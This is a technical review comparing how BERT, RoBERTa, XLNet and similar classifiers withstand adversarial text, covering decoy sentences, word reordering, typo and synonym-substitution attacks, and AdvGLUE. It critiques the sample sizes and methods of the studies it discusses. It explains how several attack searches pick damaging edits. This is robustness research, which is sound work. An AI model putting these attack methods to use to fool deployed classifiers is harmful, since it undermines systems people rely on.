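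In one case Aspillaga and colleagues examined, the question was which company took over Edison Machine Works, and the decoy sentence was "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well". All three models answered "Stark Industries" instead of "General Electric". RoBERTa gave this wrong answer a probability of 99.9%, BERT 75.5% and XLNet 43.3%. RoBERTa nevertheless had the best average score on AddOneSent, so this single example is a poor basis for comparing the models.

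AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces each one with the candidate that most lowers the victim model's expected score. The candidates are common words and words from the question. The attack requires access to the model's probabilities and can take thousands of queries per question. AddCommon works the same way but uses only common words as candidates.

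### What a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test uses one altered version $t(x)$ of each text. An attack that searches can choose from a whole set of allowed versions, $R(x)$. For a model $f$ and texts $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the two measure

$$A_{\text{fixed}}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{I}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big],\qquad A_{\text{search}}=\frac1N\sum_i \min_{x'\in R(x_i)}\mathbb{I}\big[f(x')=y_i\big],$$

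where the second formula describes a search that always finds the worst version. If $t(x)$ belongs to $R(x)$, $A_{\text{search}}$ can't be higher than $A_{\text{fixed}}$, and it may be far lower. A model can pass a fixed test because the one version it received happened to miss its weak points. TextFooler's search left the smaller BERT-Base with 9.6% on matched MNLI, whereas none of the stress tests brought BERT-Large below 56%. (The edits differ, so the search isn't responsible for the whole gap.)

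Aspillaga and colleagues reran the last step of AddSent, which selects the decoy, against each of their models, so the AddSent row in the table, unlike the others, doesn't use the same texts for all three. On decoys selected against BERT-Large, RoBERTa scored 66.0% and XLNet 62.8%. On decoys selected against the model being tested, RoBERTa scored 61.5% and XLNet 61.6%, so choosing from at most five sentences per question was enough to remove RoBERTa's lead. A three-point gap on the 1,000 questions that Jia and Liang sampled could be chance, but RoBERTa led XLNet by about that much on all six sets of decoys selected against other models.

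The AddAny and AddCommon scores require more caution because no one searched for sentences that would fool BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet. Aspillaga and colleagues reused sentences that Jia and Liang had found by searching against two recurrent systems, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. Aspillaga and colleagues' summary describes each score as the worst over four sets of these sentences, but the figures mostly match the averages. The worst AddAny scores were 68.8% for BERT, 76.3% for RoBERTa and 78.0% for XLNet.

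AddAny sentences hardly transferred even between the recurrent systems. Those made for BiDAF reduced its F1 score from 75.5 to 4.8, but Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on them, compared with 71.4 on the original passages. Sentences made for Match-LSTM reduced its score to 7.6, so it was extremely vulnerable to AddAny but would have looked fairly robust if tested only on BiDAF's sentences. The high scores of the three Transformers likewise don't show how they would perform against sentences made for them. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that these strategies are very model-specific. That is true of the finished sentences, but the search procedure can target any model that returns probabilities.

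A model can also learn to pass a fixed test without becoming more robust. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with decoys in its training passages, which raised its AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the decoy to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 before retraining. Naik and colleagues found the same problem in a recurrent network on MNLI. After training with "and false is not true", its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it fell to 49.0% when the clause was replaced with "green is not red".

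## Changed word order: where XLNet loses least

Rearranging the words of a text hurts XLNet's performance less than BERT's or RoBERTa's. Moradi and Samwald (2021) found this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, where they fine-tuned the large versions of the three models on five tasks and altered the test texts in fourteen ways. The alterations are random and don't depend on the model under test, so they are more like the stress tests than TextFooler. Seven edit letters, for example by deleting one or swapping two neighbours. The other seven edit words, for example by repeating one, changing a verb's tense or negating a sentence.

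The study also includes ELMo, an older model with 94 million weights. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters and combines two recurrent networks, one that predicts from left to right and one from right to left.

### The word-order test

The program picks a run of $M$ neighbouring words at random and rearranges them. "What is the most common eye color?" becomes "What is the common most color eye?". Moradi and Samwald don't give the value of $M$, so it is unclear how much of each text was rearranged. The table shows each model's score before and after the change, and the loss in points is in brackets.

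| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions into 50 types (F1) | 90.4 → 74.5 (15.9) | 93.1 → 78.5 (14.6) | 92.0 → 83.1 (8.9) | 84.8 → 62.9 (21.9) |
| Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 92.2 → 76.4 (15.8) | 94.0 → 77.5 (16.5) | 93.1 → 83.8 (9.3) | 87.6 → 65.9 (21.7) |
| Finding names in news (F1) | 92.6 → 70.7 (21.9) | 93.3 → 71.1 (22.2) | 92.7 → 74.8 (17.9) | 90.2 → 68.5 (21.7) |
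| Rating the similarity of two sentences (correlation × 100) | 82.5 → 72.0 (10.5) | 83.9 → 73.9 (10.0) | 83.3 → 75.3 (8.0) | 80.7 → 72.6 (8.1) |
| Answering questions from Wikipedia (F1) | 91.6 → 76.7 (14.9) | 94.9 → 79.0 (15.9) | 93.4 → 85.8 (7.6) | 85.5 → 67.3 (18.2) |

(Moradi and Samwald describe the sentiment task as having five labels, but scores above 90% are typical of the version with two.)

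RoBERTa scores highest in every row before the change, and XLNet does in every row after it. XLNet loses 10.3 points on average, while BERT and RoBERTa each lose 15.8. XLNet's lead over RoBERTa on question types could perhaps be due to chance, since the test has only about 450 questions. Its lead on the 2,210 film reviews is about five standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

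XLNet has no such advantage under the other thirteen alterations. Averaged over the six other word edits and all five tasks, it loses 9.1 points, compared with 8.9 for BERT and 9.6 for RoBERTa. For the letter edits, it loses 13.8 points, compared with 13.5 for BERT and 14.4 for RoBERTa. XLNet does worst of the four models when the program swaps two letters in a film review, scoring 73.8% against 78.3% for BERT, 78.1% for ELMo and 76.2% for RoBERTa. It also comes last on question types with swapped letters. A generally tougher model would also have done better on these other alterations, so XLNet's advantage must come from something specific to word order.

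It may seem odd that a model copes with moved words and not with moved letters. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, offer a way to compare the two. They measure how far characters travel with

$$\mathrm{IDC}=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|p'(j)-p(j)\big|,$$

where $k$ is the length of the text in characters, and $p(j)$ and $p'(j)$ are the positions of character $j$ before and after the change. They also measure how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." moves characters by 29% of the text's length on average, but the pair score stays at 0.92. Flipping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." moves them by only 4% and cuts the pair score to 0.32. Scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI and SST-2, followed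 the pair measure closely in every model that Clouâtre and colleagues tried, with or without pretraining, and followed distance only weakly. They didn't try XLNet, but its results fit the pattern if it needs intact spelling as much as other models do and differs only in how it handles whole words out of place.

### XLNet never trained on shuffled text

Moradi and Samwald suggest that XLNet's advantage may come from permutation language modelling, which may help the model capture context when some words appear in a different order, but they didn't test this. The advantage can't come from training on reordered sentences, because XLNet permutes only the factorization order (the order in which it predicts tokens) and leaves the words in their original positions. A question like "What is the common most color eye?" is therefore as unfamiliar to XLNet from pretraining as it is to BERT.

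A better version of the explanation is that each prediction order gives XLNet different context words to predict from, which might teach it not to depend on one arrangement of neighbours. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes XLNet's training as masked language modelling with random attention masks, so the two objectives are more similar in this respect than their names suggest.

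However, XLNet and BERT predict from sets of words that are similar in size. XLNet predicts only about the last sixth of each order, so it never has to work from a few scattered words. In a sequence of 512 tokens, its first prediction draws on 427 tokens and its last on 511, while BERT predicts from about 435 untouched tokens. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) also points out that XLNet permutes only a small fraction of the sequence.

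Where the hidden tokens fall may matter more than how many there are. XLNet's targets come in short runs, and when it predicts one token of a run, each of the others is hidden half the time. By a rough calculation, the token next to a target is unavailable about 30% of the time, twice the rate in BERT's training. XLNet is therefore trained more often to predict a word without its immediate neighbours, which are mostly what changed word order disrupts. Nobody has tested this idea. If it is right, XLNet's advantage comes from how its targets are chosen, and a masked model could choose them the same way.

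XLNet's use of relative positions is another possible explanation. If "eye color" moves three places to the left as a unit, the distance between the two words stays the same, and so does the part of XLNet's attention score that depends on it. BERT and RoBERTa, which use absolute positions, have to learn that the pair behaves alike in both places, though they had plenty of text to learn this from. When the program reverses the pair, the distance changes sign for XLNet too, so it is hard to say how much relative positions would help.

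The amount of pretraining text explains very little of the difference between models. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, yet their average losses differ by at most a tenth of a point. Predicting one word at a time doesn't seem to protect a model, since ELMo is trained that way and has the largest average loss (18.3 points), although its recurrent networks may be the reason.

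In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, the same group (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) compared medical versions of BERT, XLNet and ELMo on four tasks. They again reported that the XLNet model, ClinicalXLNet, was more robust to rearranged words, and they gave the same explanation. But ClinicalXLNet is the ordinary XLNet with further training on clinical notes, so it inherits the objective, the choice of targets and the relative positions together. The result makes the advantage more credible but doesn't favour any one of these as the cause.

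### How much do masked models use word order?

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, did pretrain a model on permuted sentences, but it was a masked model. They shuffled every sentence in BERT's two corpora so that no word kept its place, pretrained the smaller RoBERTa on the result, and then fine-tuned it on normal text. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points lower than that of a RoBERTa pretrained on the same corpora with natural word order.

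The loss was small even on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences that share nearly all their words have the same meaning. The model pretrained on shuffled text scored 89.7%, and the one pretrained on normal text scored 94.5%. A third model, pretrained on normal text but without position information, scored 57.2%. A masked model therefore needs some way to represent positions, but it can apparently learn most of what these tasks require about word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning texts as well, accuracy on normal test texts dropped noticeably on most tasks, and the drop on PAWS was among the largest.

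Pretraining still teaches models something about word order. Without fine-tuning, the normal model preferred the correct singular or plural verb in 91.2% of sentences from one test, compared with 59.0% for the shuffled model and 50% for guessing. *What BERT is not* (2019) found that shuffling the context also makes BERT worse at predicting missing words, though some of its predictions survive. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that models pretrained on shuffled text retain information about the original order, and that some language tasks outside GLUE need more knowledge of order than fine-tuning can supply.

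Fine-tuned classifiers often make little use of whatever word-order information they encode. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that BERT, RoBERTa and a related masked model had classified correctly and shuffled all the words of one sentence in each. On five tasks, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 50.7% only on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In the sentiment task, a classifier gave "the film 's performances are thrilling" and three shuffled versions the same label with full confidence, presumably because "thrilling" signals positive sentiment wherever it appears.

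These results raise doubts about the comparison with XLNet. Pham and colleagues found that completely shuffling one sentence lowered the similarity score only from 89.7 to 87.8. Moradi and Samwald report that BERT's score on the same dataset fell from 82.5 to 72.0 after what should be a milder change. The two studies use different correlation measures and versions of BERT, but this hardly seems enough to explain such a gap. Something besides word order may have changed in Moradi and Samwald's texts, in which case XLNet might be better at coping with that other change.

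The other doubt concerns fine-tuning, where masked models seem to learn much of their dependence on word order. Moradi and Samwald trained BERT and RoBERTa for a fixed number of passes through the data and XLNet for a fixed number of steps. Their settings imply about 10 passes for XLNet and 20 for the other two on question types, 6 and 15 on sentiment, 3 and 20 on names, and 8 and 20 on similarity. BERT and RoBERTa might therefore depend more on natural word order simply because they made more passes. The results across tasks give this explanation little support, since XLNet's advantage over BERT is smaller on names, where the imbalance is largest, than on question types. But the tasks differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence, and giving all three models the same number of passes would have removed the doubt.

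### When a model should notice

Order carries no extra information when only one arrangement of the words makes sense. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) measures this redundancy with mutual information. For an original sentence $S$ and its scrambled version $\tilde S$,

$$I(S;\tilde S)=H(S)-H(S\mid\tilde S),$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the sentence beforehand and $H(S\mid\tilde S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the scrambled words. "The cat chased the mouse" leaves some uncertainty, because the same words also make "The mouse chased the cat". Language models have trouble with some of the scrambled sentences that reveal little about the original, but for tasks such as SST-2 order hardly matters.

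Keeping the old label is therefore sensible for most film reviews and for "What is the common most color eye?", which is still a question about colour. But it can be wrong when a model compares two sentences. Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns to turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?". Models that detect duplicate questions kept 87% of their correct answers after such swaps, even though the swaps often change the meaning.

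*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) argues that knowing syntax requires at least sensitivity to word order, and finds widespread insensitivity to it in inference models, including BERT and RoBERTa. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) treats this insensitivity as a defect and trains models to mark shuffled text as invalid. A model trained this way would score very poorly on Moradi and Samwald's test, which counts only the original label as correct.

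That scoring is a weakness of the test. Moradi and Samwald had annotators check the texts with deleted words, negations and synonyms, but used the rearranged texts unchecked because they didn't expect the meaning to change. Yet in their user study, they grouped rearrangement with those three edits as changes that may alter the meaning. Twenty participants judged that 39% of the samples from this group were still meaningful and fitted the label, 12% needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. They report no separate figure for rearranged texts. If only 70% of the rearranged questions kept their label, a perfect reader would agree with the original labels about 70% of the time, and XLNet's 83.1 would partly come from predicting the original label where it no longer applied.

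The clinical study is better in this respect because Moradi and colleagues checked the rearranged texts by hand, corrected labels where the meaning had changed, and dropped texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 for each dataset. ClinicalXLNet was still more robust to changes in word order, so XLNet's advantage probably doesn't come only from insensitivity to meaning. With 200 texts, though, a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

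### Separating the explanations

Yang and colleagues have already trained the kinds of model that a proper test needs, all with 12 layers and on BERT's two corpora. Besides BERT-Base and XLNet-Base, they include the hybrid with BERT's objective on the Transformer-XL design, and an XLNet-Base whose targets don't come in runs. Yang and colleagues compared them only on unaltered text. If $\ell(m)$ is the average loss of model $m$ on rearranged texts, XLNet's advantage over BERT splits into two parts:

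$$\ell(\text{BERT})-\ell(\text{XLNet})=\big[\ell(\text{BERT})-\ell(\text{hybrid})\big]+\big[\ell(\text{hybrid})-\ell(\text{XLNet})\big].$$

The first bracket mostly measures the network design, including relative positions, and the second measures the objective and the choice of targets. Comparing XLNet with and without runs would show how much of the second bracket comes from the runs. Every model would need to be fine-tuned for the same number of passes and with several random seeds, and people would have to check the labels of the rearranged texts.

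The models should also be tested on PAWS. If permutation training helps XLNet recover the meaning of disordered text, its score should drop less than the hybrid's on the checked texts and be no lower than the hybrid's on PAWS. A lower PAWS score would suggest that XLNet is simply less sensitive to word order.

Pretraining such models takes a lot of computation. Sinha and colleagues used 64 GPUs for up to three days for each of their 12-layer models. Fine-tuning the public BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet for equal numbers of passes and repeating the word-order test with a stated $M$ would take far less. This couldn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the network design, but it would show whether unequal fine-tuning produced the advantage.

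## Word and typo attacks on XLNet and BERT sentiment classifiers

XLNet's performance dropped less than BERT's when a program rearranged words at random, but XLNet looks weaker in an experiment where the attacks searched for damaging edits. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) attacked five classifiers of film-review sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes (MR) dataset. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and two smaller masked models, DistilBERT and ALBERT. DistilBERT has fewer layers than BERT and was trained to imitate it, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer.

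The three attacks are BERT-Attack, which takes its substitute words from a masked model; a typo attack, which edits single letters; and a checklist attack, which swaps words for alternatives from a fixed list. Each table cell gives the share of texts misclassified, the average number of words changed, and the average number of queries.

| Victim | BERT-Attack | Typo attack | Checklist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
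| BERT | 100%; 3.09; 135.17 | 50%; 1.58; 381.10 | 40%; 1.06; 2.17 |
| RoBERTa | 80%; 3.14; 104.5 | 50%; 1.82; 356.62 | 20%; 1.15; 2.25 |
| DistilBERT | 100%; 3.08; 104.86 | 50%; 1.64; 355.20 | 30%; 1.12; 2.10 |
| ALBERT | 90%; 2.48; 98.67 | 80%; 1.70; 339.15 | 10%; 1.09; 2.11 |
| XLNet | 100%; 2.43; 85.33 | 90%; 1.62; 362.89 | 10%; 1.08; 2.20 |

The typo attack fooled XLNet far more often than BERT, and BERT-Attack needed fewer changes and queries to fool XLNet than to fool BERT. But the checklist attack fooled BERT more often, causing it to misclassify 40% of texts, compared with 10% for XLNet.

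### How one letter changes the input

The typo attack comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). It can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It leaves the first and last letters of each word unchanged and skips stop words and words of fewer than four letters. It took over 330 queries per text in the table because it tries every permitted edit on every eligible word, without first ranking the words by importance.

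In one of Pruthi and colleagues' examples, the predicted sentiment of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" changes from positive to negative when "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful". BERT's tokenizer has a single token for "beautiful" but none for the misspelling, so it splits the misspelling into fragments, perhaps "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". The network then has to recover the meaning from four vectors normally used in other words. An older classifier with a fixed list of whole words would lose the word entirely, replacing it with an "unknown" token.

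Pruthi and colleagues trained recurrent networks that read either whole words or single letters. The word-based network withstood typos better, even though it lost the misspelled words. One edit per sentence reduced its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, an attack success rate of 26%, and the letter-based network's from 70.3% to 32.6%, a success rate of 54%. Neither network had BERT's kind of pretraining, so the way a network reads text can double its vulnerability to typos without any change in the pretraining objective. One edit reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, a success rate of 49%, and two edits reduced it to 24.6%.

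The explanation is that fragments give the attacker more choice. "Beautiful" allows 6 swaps, 7 drops and about 200 additions. A word-based network receives the same "unknown" token in nearly every case, while BERT may receive a different sequence each time, and the attacker needs only one that works. Pruthi and colleagues measure this freedom as sensitivity:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs among } V(W(s'_1)),\ldots,V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right].$$

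Here $s'_1,\ldots,s'_n$ are the altered versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is a spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier, and $V$ converts the text into the classifier's input. With one such corrector, sensitivity to added letters was 0.8% for word-based classifiers and 19.2% for classifiers that read letters or word fragments. The counts also fit BERT's results by type of edit, since its accuracy fell to 64.1% with a swap, 59.2% with a drop, 54.3% with a keyboard error and 46.2% with an addition.

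A corrector that replaced unrecognised words with a neutral word such as "a" raised BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean text by two points. Training BERT on typo examples raised accuracy under the same attack only to 47.0%. People correctly identified the sentiment of 48 of 50 reviews with typos, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

Training defends models much better against random typos than against typos found by a search. De Wynter (2020), in *Mischief*, tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, as well as XLM, on text in which the middle letters of some words were randomly scrambled, with ten random seeds per setting. Scores fell by almost 20% on average when each eligible word had a 25% chance of being scrambled, but including scrambled words in the fine-tuning data largely restored them. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020),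 in *Adv-BERT*, found that typos in informative words harm BERT's performance most. Vitorino and colleagues' example fits this finding, because changing "without" to "wlthout" in "manages sweetness largely without stickiness" damages the word that makes the phrase a compliment.

### Probably ten texts

Vitorino and colleagues don't give the number of texts they attacked, so we can't tell whether the sample was large enough to make the gap between 90% and 50% convincing. All 15 of their misclassification rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten texts per test. They used the TextAttack library, whose default is ten texts, according to its *Attacker API Reference*.

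The query averages support this. Averaging ten or fewer whole numbers and rounding to two decimals can produce only about a third of the possible decimal endings, and 14 of the 15 query averages have one of these. The averages for changed words fit less well, since ten whole numbers can't average 3.09, but these may come from multiplying an average percentage by an average sentence length. Vitorino and colleagues also describe a rate of 100% as "almost every" text, so they may have rounded results from a larger sample, though ten texts still seems likely.

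In that case, the typo attack fooled XLNet on nine texts and BERT on five. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap this large would arise if the 14 errors had fallen at random among the 20 attempts. The probability that XLNet would have exactly nine of them is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{14}}=\frac{2520}{38760}\approx0.065,$$

and the probability of ten is about 0.005. Counting equally large gaps in BERT's disfavour doubles the total to $p\approx0.14$, so chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven. If both models received the same ten texts, a paired test is more suitable, but it gives 0.125 at best. Taken separately, nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%, and five out of ten with 19% to 81%.

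Vitorino and colleagues don't report clean accuracies, which adds to the uncertainty. TextAttack can skip texts that the model already misclassifies, and it is unclear how they counted these. RoBERTa's three query averages are all consistent with averaging over eight texts, so its 80% under BERT-Attack could mean that the model misclassified two texts from the start and the attack succeeded on all the others. This is speculative, because the same arithmetic gives no consistent number for the other models. TextAttack also takes texts from the start of the file unless the user shuffles them, so if the file is sorted by label, the sample could contain only favourable reviews. Both examples that Vitorino and colleagues published were originally classified as favourable.

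Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) reached a different ranking in another ten-text comparison, *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*. They used TextAttack on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers for the same dataset and concluded that BERT was the most affected. They based this on a single sentence. All three models changed their answer under attack, but BERT gave the sentence a 96% probability of being negative, compared with 68% for XLNet and 61% for RoBERTa.

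### Tokenizer and letter case

Even if XLNet's weakness to typos is real, its permutation objective may not be the cause. ALBERT, a masked model, misclassified 80% of the texts under the typo attack, and BERT-Attack needed almost the same number of word changes for ALBERT (2.48) as for XLNet (2.43). ALBERT and XLNet both use SentencePiece tokenizers. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses a byte-level tokenizer, and each of these three models misclassified 50% of the texts under the typo attack. The typo results therefore match the models' tokenizers better than their training objectives, though with ten texts this pattern could be chance.

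Vitorino and colleagues don't say which checkpoints (saved model weights) they downloaded. A likely candidate for XLNet is TextAttack's *xlnet-base-cased-rotten-tomatoes*, which includes a SentencePiece file and preserves letter case. TextAttack reports an accuracy of 90.7% for it. If the BERT checkpoint was the lower-cased version, as in Devabhakthini and colleagues' comparison, the two models also differed in how they treat capitals. The review sentences are entirely in lower case, including names such as "shekhar kapur". A lower-cased BERT was trained on text in this form, while XLNet was trained on text with normal capitals. Letter case can't be the whole explanation, however, because RoBERTa also preserves it and did no worse than BERT against typos.

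Other misspelling tests gave mixed results. XLNet did better than BERT on most of Aspillaga and colleagues' fixed tests of inference and question answering, but it scored lowest of four models when Moradi and Samwald swapped letters in film reviews.

### Choosing words with explanation methods

A larger experiment gives a more reliable comparison for word changes, although it didn't include typos. Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025), in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, attacked case-preserving versions of BERT-Base, DistilRoBERTa (a smaller RoBERTa) and XLNet-Base. Their attack has two steps:

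1. An explanation method identifies the words that most influence the victim's answer. The most effective of the three they tried was LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records the victim's answers, and fits a simple linear model that gives every word a weight.
2. A small language model, with at most 9 billion weights, receives each of these words with its sentence and returns one synonym, which replaces the word.

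They tested six such language models on the full test sets of four datasets: Rotten Tomatoes (1,066 texts), SST-2 (872), the hate-speech dataset FRENK (2,301) and RECCON (816), which contains dialogue lines labelled for emotion. The table shows each victim's F1 score before the attack and its average score over the six language models after it, using LIME, with the loss in brackets.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilRoBERTa | XLNet |
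|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.9 → 69.1 (14.8) | 86.1 → 66.6 (19.4) | 87.7 → 72.6 (15.0) |
| SST-2 | 92.7 → 78.6 (14.1) | 91.4 → 78.0 (13.4) | 92.6 → 78.3 (14.3) |
| FRENK | 67.4 → 48.4 (19.0) | 71.1 → 54.7 (16.4) | 72.3 → 57.8 (14.4) |
| RECCON | 63.1 → 54.7 (8.4) | 67.6 → 62.4 (5.2) | 69.8 → 64.4 (5.5) |

Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that XLNet stands out as robust, but on film reviews its score falls by almost exactly as much as BERT's. XLNet scores higher than BERT on Rotten Tomatoes after the attack because it scored higher on the clean text. On hate speech and dialogue, XLNet's score does fall less than BERT's, but so does DistilRoBERTa's, so XLNet's permutation objective isn't needed to explain the difference. The extra web text used to pretrain XLNet and RoBERTa may have helped with informal language.

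The study doesn't break down success rates or the amount of change by victim, but it gives some overall figures. With two of the language models, the attack changed the label of 9% to 10% of texts on RECCON and 15% to 17% on SST-2. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues also combine success with the amount of change in a single score,

$$\mathrm{ASM}=\mathrm{ASR}\cdot\sigma\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log r_i\right),$$

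where ASR is the share of labels changed, $r_i$ is the share of words changed in text $i$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Dividing the score by ASR and inverting $\sigma$ recovers a typical value of $r$. In a control that replaced exactly two random words, this gives 14% on RECCON, whose texts average 14 tokens, if the logarithm is to base 10. On the same assumption, the full attack changed about 20% of the words on RECCON and 21% to 22% on SST-2.

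TextFooler changed 17% of the words in film-review sentences and overturned 87% of BERT's correct answers. The newer attack is much weaker because it accepts one synonym per word without checking whether another would do more damage. Some of its success comes from poor synonyms. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six language models, turned "not infrequently breathtaking" into "not occasionally stunning" and replaced "dare" in "how dare you!" with a Chinese word. The most damaging of the six also preserved meaning less well than average, according to an automatic similarity score.

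### A classifier that no attack can fool

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report much larger differences. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%. BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa, and TextFooler never fooled Flan-T5, a Google model that answers by generating text. They describe RoBERTa and Flan-T5 as remarkably resilient.

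The clean accuracies suggest that something went wrong before the attacks began. BERT's task was SST-2, where guessing gives about 50% and a fine-tuned BERT-Base scores above 90%. RoBERTa got 7 of 20 texts right, or 35%, although its clean accuracy is 20% in the summary table. Gidatkar and colleagues say they tested RoBERTa on question answering with SQuAD, but its inputs averaged only 8.7 words, far too few to include SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs. Most likely, the output layers of at least BERT and RoBERTa had never been fine-tuned for their tasks.

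A classifier of that kind can easily have an attack success rate of 0%. If it gives every text the same label, it will be right whenever that label is correct, and no edit can change its answer. It would then count as perfectly robust despite being useless. It is unknown whether RoBERTa behaved this way, but its individual predictions would show it.

BERT-Attack's 0% success rate against RoBERTa comes from only seven attacked texts, so the true rate could be as high as about 41%. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap from the 80% that Vitorino and colleagues reported for RoBERTa under the same attack, because at that rate seven attacks would all fail only about once in 78,000 trials. In Gidatkar and colleagues' study, BERT-Attack fooled BERT on all seven texts it attacked, a statistically significant difference from RoBERTa (Fisher's test, $p\approx0.0006$). However, this difference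 isn't useful for comparing the two models, since neither classifier could do the task.

Gidatkar and colleagues also mistake the roughly 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa for the computation needed to defend it. The attacker has to make those queries, and RoBERTa had no added defence.

### What a sound comparison needs

The number of texts depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an experiment has an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% level if each model receives about

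$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

texts. Detecting 60% against 50% takes about 385. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,560, more than the whole Rotten Tomatoes test set, though giving all the models the same texts and using a paired test can reduce this. The texts should be a random sample with both labels, and success rates should cover only texts that every model classified correctly before the attack. Because fine-tuning itself varies, each model also needs several training runs.

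Each checkpoint should be named and its accuracy on clean text reported. On Rotten Tomatoes, Devabhakthini and colleagues list 87.6% for BERT, 89.9% for RoBERTa and 90.8% for XLNet, so a clean accuracy near 50% would signal a fault. Using the case-preserving BERT, as Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues did, removes one difference between BERT and XLNet. ALBERT is worth including in typo tests because it combines a masked objective with XLNet's type of tokenizer. If ALBERT and XLNet remained the weakest in a large sample, the tokenizer would be the first thing to investigate.

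Researchers also have to set the attack's limits themselves instead of relying on the software's defaults. TextAttack now gives BERT-Attack 8 candidates per word, down from 48 in the original paper. Vitorino and colleagues probably used the larger number, since changing three words with eight candidates each, plus one query for each of about 21 words in the ranking step, would take only about 45 queries. TextAttack's typo attack edits one word by default, but they report averages between 1.58 and 1.82, so they must have raised the limit to a value they don't report. The library doesn't limit queries unless the user does. Reporting success after one edit, after two edits, and at several query limits would show whether XLNet misclassifies a text after the first typo or only after an attacker has made hundreds of attempts.

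## AdvGLUE: attacks built on one model and tried on others

Most of the attacks described so far produce different texts for each victim, and some comparisons rest on very few texts. AdvGLUE tests every model on the same 4,978 texts. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated altered texts by attacking BERT and RoBERTa, selected those that fooled several models, and had people check the labels. The test set is hidden, so developers upload a model and receive its scores. Using this many texts solves the sample-size problem, but the models used to make the texts affect which models do well on them.

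### How the texts were made and selected

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MNLI, QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (a small entailment test with two labels). Models train on the ordinary GLUE data, and only the test texts are adversarial.

The texts in AdvGLUE come from 14 methods. Five edit words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the typo attack TextBugger, SememePSO (which takes substitutes from a dictionary of word meanings) and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines typos with substitutions. Three methods rewrite whole sentences, and two add distractions such as "and true is true" or a random web address. The other four supply examples that people wrote or built from templates, including ANLI and the decoy sentences of Jia and Liang.

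For the word edits and rewritten sentences, the procedure has four steps:

1. The attacks run against three surrogate models, meaning stand-ins for the eventual victims: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. An example stays only if it also fools the other two surrogates.
3. Word edits that change more than 15% of the words drop out. For rewritten sentences, an automatic score picks the versions closest to the original.
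4. Five crowd workers label each remaining example. At least four must agree, and their label must be the original one.

The appendix to *Adversarial GLUE* breaks down the losses. The table shows what happened to every 100 successful word-level attacks, averaged over the five methods.

| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
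| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
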